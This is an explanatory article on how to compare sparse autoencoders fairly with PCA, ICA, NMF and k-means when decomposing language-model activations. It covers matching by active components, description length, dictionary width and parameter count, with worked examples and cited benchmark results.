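# Fair comparison of sparse autoencoders with simpler decompositions

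## Sparse autoencoders and simpler methods written in one form

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions picked from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks compute internally, use SAEs to turn that state into pieces a person can inspect. Principal component analysis, clustering and several other statistical methods, most of them decades older, also break vectors into sums of directions, usually with much less computation. Whether the SAE does this better depends heavily on how we compare them, because the methods differ in several respects at once. Writing them all in one formula makes those differences easy to list.

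### Activations, and why researchers take them apart

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token has a vector of numbers called its activation, whose length is d. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the input of an SAE as the activation of one token at one layer. In Pythia-70M, a small open model often used in this literature, d is 512 in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

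A single neuron (one of the d positions in an activation) often responds to several unrelated things, so the obvious way to read an activation, one number at a time, often doesn't work. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the network represents more features (properties of the text, such as "this is French") than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually orthogonal directions, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, so the feature directions have to overlap, and a reading along one of them picks up some of the others.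 The network can tolerate this if only a few features are present on any one token. If the hypothesis is right, the useful units are directions rather than neurons, there are more than d of them, and most are absent most of the time. SAEs build in all three properties, which the older methods mostly do not.

### The common formula

Bricken and colleagues write the decomposition of an activation x as

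x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, or for short, x ≈ b + Dz.

Here b is a fixed offset, often the mean activation. Each dᵢ is a component, a fixed direction in the space of activations (in an SAE, people also call it a latent). The matrix D, with the components as its columns, is the dictionary, and the number of components m is its width. The list of weights z is the code. The dictionary stays the same for every token while the code changes, and the procedure that computes z from x is the encoder. L0 is the number of non-zero weights in the code, averaged over tokens. (SAE papers often call the entries of z "activations" too, which is confusing; here they are always weights.)

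The formula is not new. Bricken and colleagues call it an ordinary matrix factorization, and Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write k-means, principal component analysis, non-negative matrix factorization and SAEs as one optimisation problem, which is to choose the dictionary D and the codes z that minimise the squared reconstruction error. The methods differ in the constraints they put on D and z, and in the encoder.

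An SAE puts almost no constraint on D. The components can point anywhere, can overlap, and normally outnumber the dimensions; training commonly fixes only their length, at 1. The constraint falls on z, which must have few non-zero entries and, in most designs, no negative ones. The encoder is a single layer,

z = σ(W(x − b) + c),

where W is a learned matrix, c is a learned vector of biases, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. If σ is ReLU, every negative entry becomes zero, and the training loss adds a penalty on the total size of the weights: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with x̂ the reconstruction and λ the strength of the penalty. If σ is TopK, only the k largest entries survive, so L0 equals k by construction and the penalty can go. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call TopK the most popular choice at present. For a sense of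 scale, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, train TopK SAEs with m = 4d and k = 64. In Pythia-70M that makes 2,048 components, of which 64 are active on each token.

Nelson and colleagues contrast this with classical sparse coding, which has the same D and z but no trained encoder. For each new x, a sparse-coding algorithm searches for the code with at most k non-zero entries that gives the smallest error, but an exact search is generally intractable. The SAE replaces the search with one matrix multiplication, which is fast but may miss the best code.

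Principal component analysis (PCA) constrains the dictionary and leaves the code z free. The components must be orthogonal and of unit length, so there can be at most d of them. The encoder is the transposed dictionary, z = Dᵀ(x − b), where b is the mean, so *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) presents PCA as an autoencoder with tied weights. The first component points along the direction in which the activations vary most, and each later one along the direction of most remaining variation. For any k, the first k components give the smallest squared error possible with k directions shared by all tokens. But the code is dense, with nearly every weight non-zero on every token. Getting a low L0 requires discarding weights, either by keeping the same k leading components for all tokens or by keeping the k largest weights on each token. *Sparse Modeling for Image and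 Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) explains that with an orthogonal dictionary, per-token selection gives the best possible code of that sparsity.

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for components whose weights are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one weight doesn't help predict the others. Mairal and colleagues describe a version that first whitens the data, rescaling it so that it varies equally in all directions and without correlation. It then searches for the rotation that makes the weights as independent as possible, often by looking for weights whose distribution is far from Gaussian. A weight that is near zero on most tokens and occasionally large has such a distribution, so ICA resembles sparse methods. But ICA doesn't force small weights to be exactly zero, so its code is dense, and the standard method has at most d components. *ICA Lens*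 (2026) presents ICA as a lightweight alternative to SAEs for language models.

Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) has no offset and requires every entry of D and z to be zero or positive, so components cannot cancel each other. It applies only to non-negative activations, such as neuron outputs after a ReLU, which excludes the residual stream. Fel and colleagues therefore use variants such as Semi-NMF, which keeps the codes non-negative but allows dictionary entries of either sign.

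K-means clustering, which sorts activations into groups, also fits the formula. The columns of D are the cluster centres, b is zero, and z has a single 1 at the nearest centre and zeros elsewhere. L0 is therefore exactly 1, and the active weight is the same for every activation. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) use this in *SplInterp* to place SAEs between k-means and PCA. K-means divides the space into regions and gives every activation in a region the same reconstruction. A TopK SAE also divides the space into regions, one for each set of k active components, but the reconstruction varies linearly with x within each region. PCA treats the whole space as one region with a single linear map.

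The network's own neurons are the degenerate case, in which D is the identity matrix, b is zero, and z is x itself. The reconstruction is perfect without any training, and L0 is the number of non-zero neurons.

### One activation, encoded several ways

We use six activations in two dimensions as an example: (2, 0), (4, 0), (0, 2), (0, 4), (−2, −2) and (−4, −4). Their mean is (0, 0), so b can be zero throughout. They lie on three rays from the origin, which is the structure a sparse dictionary assumes. The example therefore favors the sparse dictionary, and the errors we compute here are not evidence about real networks. We fit each method to these six activations and then encode a seventh, x = (4, 1).

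PCA finds the components (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and the leading one accounts for three quarters of the variance. The weights for x are 3.54 and 2.12. Using both components reconstructs x exactly, while using only the leading one gives (2.5, 2.5).

K-means with three clusters puts its centres at (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−3, −3). It reconstructs x as the nearest centre, (3, 0).

For the sparse dictionary, assume that training has found the three rays (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.71, −0.71), and that the encoder uses these same directions with zero biases. Their dot products with x are 4, 1 and −3.54. ReLU sets the negative one to zero, giving the code (4, 1, 0), which reconstructs x exactly. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the largest, giving the code (4, 0, 0) and the reconstruction (4, 0).

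| Method | Code for (4, 1) | L0 | Width | Stored numbers | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | (4, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| PCA, both components | (3.54, 2.12) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| PCA, leading component | (3.54) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| K-means, three clusters | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Sparse dictionary, ReLU | (4, 1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Sparse dictionary, TopK with k = 1 | (4, 0, 0) | 1 | 3 | 17 | 1 |

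The stored numbers are the parameters, meaning the directions or centres plus any offset. The figure of 17 is for a standard SAE, whose encoder has its own directions and biases (2dm + m + d parameters in general), although the encoder here reuses the dictionary.

At an L0 of 2, the neurons, PCA and the sparse dictionary tie at zero error. The tie means little, because any two non-parallel directions can reconstruct any point in a plane. At an L0 of 1, the sparse dictionary has an error of 1, against 2 for k-means and 4.5 for PCA, but it stores about three times as many numbers as k-means. With the same seventeen numbers, k-means could store eight cluster centres, and six centres are enough to put one on each of the original activations. The centre nearest to x is then (4, 0), and the k-means error drops to 1, the same as the sparse dictionary's.

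One also cannot simply equalise the widths, because PCA cannot have a third component in two dimensions. One could cut the sparse dictionary down to two components, but if it keeps (1, 0) and (0, 1), its non-negative weights cannot produce (−4, −4), and the encoder returns a code of zeros. Even at the matched L0 of 1, the k-means code only picks one of three centres, while the codes from PCA and the sparse dictionary also include a number.

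The methods also differ in their encoders and training, and no single adjustment removes all of these differences. PCA projects x onto its components, k-means measures the distance from x to each centre, and an SAE multiplies x by a learned matrix and sets most of the resulting entries to zero. All three are trained to reduce squared error, but PCA has an exact solution, k-means alternates between assigning points and moving centres, and an SAE uses gradient descent. If σ is ReLU, the SAE's loss also includes a sparsity penalty, which trades some reconstruction accuracy for sparsity.

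### What to hold equal and what to score

Comparing these methods requires choosing what to hold equal and what to score. One can hold equal L0, width, the number of parameters, or the training computation and data. Possible scores include the reconstruction error, the damage to the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and how well single components match concepts that people can name. Some quantities can be either held equal or scored. For example, one can fix L0 and compare variance explained (the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures), or the reverse.

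Researchers have compared SAEs with simpler methods since they first used SAEs on language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) compared their SAEs with neurons, random directions, PCA and ICA. They scored each component by how well a language model could predict, from a written description of the component, where it was active.

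The two choices interact. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, that an SAE with infinite width and an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and still offer no insight into the model. K-means with one centre per activation does the same. If a comparison matches only L0 and scores only reconstruction, a method can score better by using more components.

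Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, decompose vectors that a model of satellite imagery produces for each ten-metre pixel of land, with d = 64 in one of their two datasets. They hold L0 equal across SAEs, PCA, ICA, NMF and the raw dimensions, but not width. At an L0 of 16, PCA uses the same 16 components for every pixel, while their reference SAE picks an average of 16 per pixel out of 1,024. They also include an SAE of the same width and L0 whose components stay at random values, so that only the encoder learns. They score reconstruction, how many known land-cover concepts each component matches, and over what distances on the ground it varies.

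## Holding the number of active components equal

Most comparisons of decompositions hold L0 equal and measure how well each method reconstructs the activations. Karvonen and colleagues note that papers proposing new SAE designs usually treat this trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as their main result. L0 is a natural quantity to match because a person explaining one token has to look at every active component. It is also easy to match between SAEs. TopK sets L0 directly, and with other designs researchers adjust the sparsity penalty until the average L0 is near the target.

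PCA has no setting for the number of active components. In GPT-2 (d = 768), its dense code has an L0 of 768 and no reconstruction error. Comparing it with an SAE at an L0 of 64 means dropping most of its coefficients, and the result depends a lot on which ones.

### Three ways to give PCA an L0

The usual method is to keep the first k components for every token. If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d are the variances of the activations along the principal components, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

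FVU = (λₖ₊₁ + … + λ_d) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

An SAE can pick a different set of k components for each token. If it beats fixed PCA, that may be because its directions are better or because it can select among them, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

Adaptive PCA keeps the k weights that are largest in absolute value on each token. The squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped weights, so its error is never higher than that of fixed PCA at the same k. Like the SAE, adaptive PCA can choose different components for each token, but it chooses from at most d directions.

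One can also keep every component and count them all as active, as Karvonen and colleagues do in SAEBench. They fit PCA on 200 million activations and treat each principal component as if it were an SAE component, so PCA reconstructs perfectly at an L0 close to d. In Gemma-2-2B, the larger of their two main models, d is 2,304, while their SAEs have L0s from 20 to about 1,000. They can use PCA as a baseline for tests of single components, but they can't compare its reconstruction with an SAE's at the same L0.

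### Fixed and adaptive PCA at 64 active components

Delisle and Tan compared both the fixed and the adaptive baseline with TopK SAEs in nine language models. They fitted PCA on one million middle-layer activations, trained SAEs of width 4d on five million, and scored all the methods on the same 100,000. They excluded the largest principal component from the score because it holds so much of the variance that it would hide everything else. PCA could use 64 components in addition to that one. The table gives the share of the remaining variance that each method left unexplained in six of the models. The last column shows how much of the gap between fixed PCA and the SAE closes when PCA can choose its components separately for each token.

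| Model | d | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE | Gap closed by selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 0.336 | 0.211 | 0.116 | 57% |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.141 | 45% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.523 | 0.426 | 0.207 | 31% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.595 | 0.472 | 0.316 | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.247 | 24% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.745 | 0.639 | 0.282 | 23% |

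The SAE beats both versions of PCA in all nine models, but the margin depends on which version is the baseline. In GPT-2, the SAE leaves about a quarter as much variance unexplained as fixed PCA, but about two fifths as much as adaptive PCA. In Pythia-70M, more than half of the apparent benefit of a learned dictionary disappears when PCA can also select its components for each input.

Selection helps PCA less in most of the larger models, possibly because 64 components are an eighth of the dimensions of Pythia-70M but only a sixty-fourth of those of Llama-3.1-8B. An L0 of 64 is therefore a much tighter limit in the larger model.

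The budgets are not quite equal either, since the standard SAE has to reconstruct the largest component out of its own 64. To put the SAE on the same terms as PCA, Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on activations with that component removed, then added it back. This hardly changes the result in GPT-2 (0.138 instead of 0.141), but in Qwen-2.5-7B the SAE's figure falls from 0.316 to 0.212, so the table considerably understates the SAE's lead there. The table could also overstate the SAE's lead, because the 100,000 activations come from the SAE's own training data. But on held-out text the GPT-2 SAEs leave the same 0.141, averaged over five training runs.

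Selection can help a lot even with untrained directions. In Benson and colleagues' work on satellite embeddings, an encoder that picks 16 of 1,024 random directions explains 78% of the variance in one dataset, compared with 70% for the first 16 principal components. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar result for PCA in GPT-2. Sorting the activations into 256 clusters and giving each cluster its own 16 principal components explains 84.0% of held-out variance, compared with 74.5% for a single PCA with 256 components. However, the clustered version stores 4,096 directions, and L0 does not measure the number stored.

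### The cost of naming the active components

Codes with the same L0 can differ by hundreds of bits per token, because L0 counts the weights in a code but not the information about which components they belong to. Fixed PCA needs no such information because it uses the same components on every token. An SAE with 64 active components out of 3,072, the width in GPT-2, has C(3072, 64) possible active sets, so identifying the set takes log₂ C(3072, 64) ≈ 444 bits per token if all sets are equally likely. Adaptive PCA selects 64 of 767 components (768 minus the one set aside), which takes about 313 bits under the same assumption.

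Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to count these bits and use the total in place of L0. They imagine sending activations to another person by transmitting the code for each token and, once, the dictionary. The description length is the number of bits this takes. Among all decompositions whose error stays below a chosen tolerance, one should prefer the one with the shortest description. For the code alone they give an upper bound,

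description length ≤ L0 × (B + log₂ m),

where B is the number of bits needed for each weight and log₂ m is the cost of naming one component out of m.

They apply it to a public GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65 and a width of 25,000. At 7 bits per weight, the SAE needs 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 neurons directly takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits. They also consider a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that L0 is 1. They put this at 13,993 bits, which seems to be a mistake. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so naming one entry takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. The formula adds 7 bits for the weight, for a total of 2,006, but the published figure is 7 times 1,999. The SAE still has the shortest description of the three, but its lead over the one-entry-per-text dictionary is far smaller than published.

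The bound is also loose because it includes bits for the order in which the components are named, although that order carries no information. For 64 components out of 3,072, the bound counts 741 bits for the names, but 444 are enough.

A dictionary with a lower L0 can have a longer description length. Suppose two properties A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, independently, so that both occur on 1%. A dictionary with one component for each has an L0 of 0.20. Adding a third component for "A and B together", and using the first two only when A or B occurs alone, lowers L0 to 0.19. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this kind of splitting always lowers L0. But if we count bits by the entropy of each on-off choice, the split dictionary needs 0.954 bits per token and the plain one needs 0.938. If A and B instead occur together on 5% of tokens, the split dictionary needs only 0.859 bits and the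 plain one still needs 0.938, so giving the combination its own component is reasonable.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with many combinations of width and L0, kept those with the same reconstruction error, and computed the description length of each. Wide SAEs with a low L0 learned components that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while narrow SAEs with a high L0 learned small fragments, some of them similar to principal components. An SAE between these extremes had the shortest description length, and its components looked like pen strokes. This is encouraging, but MNIST is the only dataset they searched this way, and it is much simpler than a language model's activations.

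The proposal has practical problems too. The result depends on the error tolerance and the precision of the weights, which someone has to choose. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that their GPT-2 example doesn't hold the error equal, since the SAE explains 93% of the variance while the two alternatives lose nothing. They also leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary, arguing that these are negligible once there are enough activations to send. This is fair for a large dataset, but it means that a method with a huge dictionary is penalized only for the longer names its components need. Finding the minimum also requires training a range of SAEs. Finally, a short code may be hard to read, so Ayonrinde and colleagues separately require that a person be able to understand each component without reference to the others.

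Later work has used description length for choices that L0 handles badly. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, group components into blocks that switch on together, so one active block has several weights. It isn't obvious whether L0 should count blocks or weights, and reconstruction error alone always favors bigger blocks. They use description length to choose the block size in a vision model, and find that blocks give shorter descriptions than single directions.

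A rough calculation for GPT-2 suggests that counting bits would not change the result of Delisle and Tan's comparison. The calculation uses 7 bits for each SAE weight and 8 for each PCA weight, because PCA weights can be negative.

| Method, 64 active components | Bits for names | Bits for weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed PCA | 0 | 512 | 512 |
| Adaptive PCA | 313 | 512 | 825 |
| SAE | 444 | 448 | 892 |

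With the SAE's 892 bits, fixed PCA could keep 111 components instead of 64. The first 64 explain 45.5% of the variance, an average of 0.71 percentage points each, and no later component can explain more than that. The 47 extra components therefore add at most 33 points, which leaves at least 21% unexplained, against 14% for the SAE. Adaptive PCA could keep only 69 components, and by the same argument it would leave at least 31% unexplained. The SAE still explains more variance than either, but its margin over fixed PCA at equal bits is unknown. At 5 bits per SAE weight and 6 per PCA weight, however, fixed PCA could keep 127 components, and this bound would no longer show that the SAE explains more.

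### Equal L0 or equal variance explained

A method's frontier is the curve of its error plotted against L0. The vertical distance between two frontiers is the difference in error at the same L0. The horizontal distance is how many more active components one method needs to reach the same error, or equivalently the same variance explained.

The two distances can give quite different impressions, because frontiers are often flat. In a separate set of GPT-2 runs, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs at three values of k. The share of variance outside the largest component that was left unexplained was 0.183 at k = 32, 0.149 at k = 64 and 0.113 at k = 128. Suppose another method leaves 0.183 unexplained at an L0 of 64. It explains 3.4 percentage points less variance than the SAE with the same L0, which sounds minor, but it needs twice as many components as the SAE that explains the same variance, which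 sounds serious. On a steep part of the frontier, the difference in error would be large and the difference in L0 small.

In GPT-2, the SAE does better than PCA both at equal L0 and at equal reconstruction error. At an L0 of 64, adaptive PCA leaves 0.362 unexplained and the SAE leaves 0.141. An SAE with 32 active components leaves only about half as much unexplained as adaptive PCA does with 64, so the SAE needs fewer than half as many components to match it. Adaptive PCA would need at least 87 components to reach 0.141, because no additional weight can explain more than the average of the first 64. The actual number is probably a good deal higher, since the weights get smaller further down the list.

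Which method does better can also depend on the level at which they are matched. PCA reaches zero error once it uses all d components, while a trained SAE normally leaves some error however many it uses, so PCA does better when the task requires near-perfect reconstruction. A single matched pair is therefore weak evidence, whether the matching is on L0 or on variance explained. If one method's error frontier lies below the other's over the whole range of interest, both kinds of matching rank the methods the same way, though the size of the gap may differ.

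### Comparing over a range of L0

Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200 and comparing them with baselines trained in the same way. Many of their scores correlate strongly with L0, so a new method can look better or worse than the method it is compared with just because its L0 is slightly different. Training at several L0 values shows whether the new method improves on the whole frontier or only moves along it. In their experiments, they aimed for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 at each width. Designs that rely on a sparsity penalty did not always hit these targets exactly, which is another reason to compare curves instead of single points.

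In their results, the best SAE design depends on the range of L0 tested. Below an L0 of 100, the seven designs differ clearly in reconstruction quality, with BatchTopK (a variant of TopK that lets the number of active components differ between tokens) the best and ReLU the worst. Between 100 and 500, most of these differences nearly disappear. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn coarse and fine components together, score best on five of the eight metrics when L0 is between 40 and 200, but above 200 they often have no advantage. ReLU SAEs do poorly on most metrics, but above 200 they are the best for detecting a concept with a classifier that uses a single component. Two properly run experiments, one only at an L0 of 50 and the other only at 300, could therefore support different choices of design.

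The best L0 also depends on the task. A low L0 often helps people understand the components, while a high one improves reconstruction. Scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation, two tests of whether separate concepts end up in separate components, are best at an L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise across their metrics. That is sensible advice for choosing one SAE for general use, but it is less satisfactory as a rule for comparing methods, since even the full recommended sweep, from 20 to 200, stops well short of 400.

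### When the matched L0 is the wrong one

A more basic objection is that the chosen L0 may be wrong for the data. If it is, comparing dictionaries at that L0 favors an incorrect one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, demonstrate this with artificial activations whose true features are known. Their larger experiment has 50 orthogonal feature directions, and each activation is the sum of those present, 11 on average. The correct dictionary therefore has an L0 of 11. When L0 is restricted to 5, the correct dictionary has a mean squared error of 4.88, while an SAE trained at that L0 has an error of only 2.73. The correct dictionary therefore looks much worse on a plot of error against L0.

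The trained SAE wins because it mixes features that tend to occur together. If two features usually appear on the same token, a component that points between them can represent both while using only one of the five active components allowed. A smaller experiment confirms that the training objective causes this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took a setup with five features and a true L0 of 2, started an SAE at the correct dictionary, and trained it with L0 set to 1.8. Training moved the SAE away from the correct dictionary, and its components took on parts of a feature that was correlated with their own.

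Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, prove a general version. Suppose the concepts are orthogonal directions of length 1, each either present or absent. For a dictionary that gives each component a single concept, they show that

squared error + L0 = average number of concepts present.

Each active component then removes exactly one unit of error. If 11 concepts are present on average and the code represents 5, the remaining error is 6. A component that combines two concepts can remove two units when both are present, so it does better if they occur together often enough. So whenever the best dictionary at some L0 mixes concepts, any unmixed dictionary needs a higher L0 to reconstruct as well. Mencattini and colleagues also assume that every component is a sum of whole concepts, and they don't claim that real activations satisfy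 these conditions.

Equal L0 can therefore favor the wrong dictionary. It is harder to say how often this happens in language models, because nobody knows their true L0, or whether they have one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for it indirectly, by measuring the dot products between components and activations. If each component stands for one feature, most components should be nearly perpendicular to a typical activation, so large dot products across much of the dictionary suggest that components mix features. In the artificial data, this measure is lowest at exactly the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rises sharply once L0 falls below about 200, which is also roughly where classifiers that use a few components work best. They conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0.

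The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive but not strong. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the measure is almost flat over a wide range of L0, so it rules out very low values but does not identify a correct one. At an L0 of 750, some components seem to become cleaner while others become more mixed, so different components may have different ideal settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the measure as a useful but imperfect guide. The SAEBench results also suggest that the best L0 depends on the purpose, so 200 may be right for classifiers but not for most other purposes.

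The objection still affects how to read the comparison with PCA. Delisle and Tan's SAE for Gemma-2-2B has an L0 of 64, about a third of the value that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso favor for a neighboring layer (though with a dictionary more than three times as wide). It reconstructs better than PCA with 64 components. But an SAE trained at k = 64 can adapt its directions to that limit, including by mixing features, while PCA has the same components at every k. Some of the SAE's lead could come from this mixing, and reconstruction error cannot show how much.

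Letting each method use its own best L0 doesn't make the comparison fair if the score is reconstruction error, because a higher L0 nearly always reduces the error. It works better for scores that peak at some intermediate L0, such as classification accuracy from a few components. For those scores, one can choose each method's L0 on one set of data, compare the methods on another, and report the L0 values next to the scores.

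## Holding dictionary width and parameter count equal

Methods matched on L0 can still differ in dictionary size, so a fair comparison also needs to control for size. Researchers can match the number of components or the number of parameters, but both are harder to match than L0.

### What unlimited width allows

Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case with infinite width and an L0 of 1. Reconstruction is then perfect, but each code only labels a whole activation and doesn't show what different activations have in common.

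In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) shows that the usual training loss with a sparsity penalty favors this kind of solution. Suppose a token activates two perpendicular components with weights 3 and 4, so the penalty applies to a total weight of 7. A single component pointing straight at the activation gives the same reconstruction with a weight of 5. With enough components available, the best dictionary therefore uses only one per activation. Activations on the same ray from the offset can share a component, and those very close to the offset need none. Dorrell assumes an encoder that always finds the best code, so a real SAE may not find this solution.

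Real SAEs are far from this limit. If activations with d = 2,304 pointed equally in all directions, explaining half of their squared length at an L0 of 1 would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ components. Real activations are much less spread out, but a dictionary that has only memorized its training activations will still do badly on new text. The number of components also doesn't have to grow forever. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) varied the dictionary size for toy networks with 64 hidden neurons, from half to 16 times that number. The number of features leveled off with a strong enough penalty but kept growing with a weak one. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, and at a fixed k, widening the dictionary can only lower the best achievable error.

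Ayonrinde and colleagues' description-length measure penalizes width, but each doubling of the dictionary adds only about one bit per active component. For the GPT-2 SAE with 64 active components and 892 bits per token, doubling the width adds about 64 bits, or 7%. This is enough to rule out extremely wide dictionaries, but it hardly affects the choice between 16,000 and 32,000 components.

### Matching the number of components

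In Gemma-2-2B, PCA has at most 2,304 components, while an SAE with 32 times the activation dimension has 73,728 latents. Karvonen and colleagues point out this mismatch in their PCA baseline. The only way to match the widths is to make the SAE narrower.

Even then, m = 2d is probably a fairer match than m = d. PCA weights can be negative, while most SAEs allow only non-negative weights and so need two opposite components to replace one principal component. Splitting each principal component into a positive and a negative half gives 2d one-sided components, with the same L0 and the same reconstruction. By this count, PCA in Gemma-2-2B has a width of 4,608. The narrowest SAEs in SAEBench, with about 4,000 components, are close to a fair match, while the widest are 14 times as wide as PCA.

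An SAE as narrow as PCA can show whether learned directions are better than the same number of orthogonal ones. It is a poor test of SAEs as researchers intend them, though, because they use SAEs on the hypothesis that there are more features than dimensions. Narrow and wide SAEs are therefore both useful baselines. Benson and colleagues find that, at an L0 of 16, choosing PCA components separately for each pixel closes 67% of the gap between PCA and their SAE in one dataset and 50% in the other. The rest of the gap could come from the SAE's learned directions or its extra width, and a narrow SAE would help separate the two.

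### Matching the number of parameters

A standard SAE stores two directions for each component, one in the encoder and one in the decoder, while a tied SAE uses the same direction for both. The table gives the parameter counts for d = 2,304 and m = 73,728, excluding offsets and biases, which add comparatively few parameters.

| Method | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, first 64 components | 64d | 147,456 |
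| PCA, all components | d² | 5,308,416 |
| K-means, 73,728 centres | md | 169,869,312 |
| Tied SAE | md | 169,869,312 |
| Untied SAE | 2md | 339,738,624 |

The untied SAE has 64 times as many parameters as the full PCA. The ratio of free parameters is about twice that, because the principal components must be orthogonal and of unit length, which leaves only d(d − 1)/2 of their entries free to vary.

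Matching parameter counts changes the methods themselves. An untied SAE limited to PCA's 5.3 million parameters could have only 1,152 components, half the number of dimensions, so its dictionary would no longer be overcomplete. With the SAE's 340 million parameters, one could sort the activations into 64 clusters and fit a full PCA to each, which is no longer ordinary PCA, or run k-means with 147,456 centres. These are still reasonable baselines.

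*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) compares two kinds of SAE with equal parameter counts. One is an ordinary SAE with fewer components. The other keeps its full width but stores only a few non-zero numbers per component, in positions chosen at random before training. In Pythia-70M, for example, a wide SAE with 4,096 components and 200 numbers in each has as many decoder entries as an ordinary SAE with 1,600 components. The SAEs were scored on loss recovered, which is 1 for the intact model and 0 for the model with the activation removed. The wide SAE scored 0.10 to 0.21 higher at every parameter count where the two could be compared. They could not be compared at seven numbers per component, because the ordinary SAE would have had only 56 components, fewer than the 64 that should be active. Mendoza-Smith concludes that shrinking the dictionary changes the sparse-coding problem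 as well as the parameter count.

In two larger models, the narrow ordinary SAE instead scored higher than the wide one, by about 0.01 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.06 to 0.115 in Llama-3.2-1B. Much of this gap seems to come from the encoder. When Mendoza-Smith replaced both encoders with a slower search for the best code, the gap in one Llama comparison fell from 0.060 to 0.007, though at a larger budget most of it remained. The ordinary SAE also had about twice as many learned parameters, because the match covers only decoder entries. It has a separate encoder of the same size as its decoder, while the wide one reuses its decoder.

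The same factor of two appears when comparing a tied SAE with an untied one. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tied SAE based on matching pursuit, a classical sparse-coding algorithm that picks the component that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on the remainder. On MNIST digits with 1,000 components, it reconstructed better than four standard designs at every L0 tested, despite having half as many parameters. At an L0 of 10, it also kept improving as the dictionary widened, while the others leveled off. Matching parameters instead of width would have doubled the tied SAE's width and probably increased its lead. Tying the weights may not be what helped, though, because the tied SAE also uses more computation to find each code.

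### Components that add nothing

Dictionary width and parameter count can both overstate the size of a dictionary, because some components may be duplicates or never become active. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a matching-pursuit SAE for Pythia-160M with about 3,000 components and an L0 of 32 explained 96% of the variance, compared with 90% for a TopK SAE of the same width. But 874 of the matching-pursuit SAE's components were duplicates, against 15 for TopK, and only 72% of its dictionary was usable. It therefore reconstructed better than TopK with roughly 2,200 distinct components, while TopK had nearly 3,000.

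Unused components can also reverse a ranking. In their first release, Karvonen and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs suffered less than other designs from absorption, a fault in which a component for a general concept fails to activate on some of its instances. After they improved the training of these SAEs, the ReLU design did worst. They think the earlier SAEs looked good because many of their components were dead, meaning they never activated. The designs had different numbers of working components despite their equal nominal widths. Reporting the number of live, distinct components next to the width takes little effort, and I see no good reason to leave it out.

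### How SAEBench's scores change with width

Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 components on the same data in the same order. In Gemma-2-2B, loss recovered and the autointerp score generally rose with width for all seven designs. The autointerp score is a test of written descriptions like the one Cunningham and colleagues used. It is averaged over 1,000 randomly sampled live components, so a few high-scoring components cannot explain the improvement.

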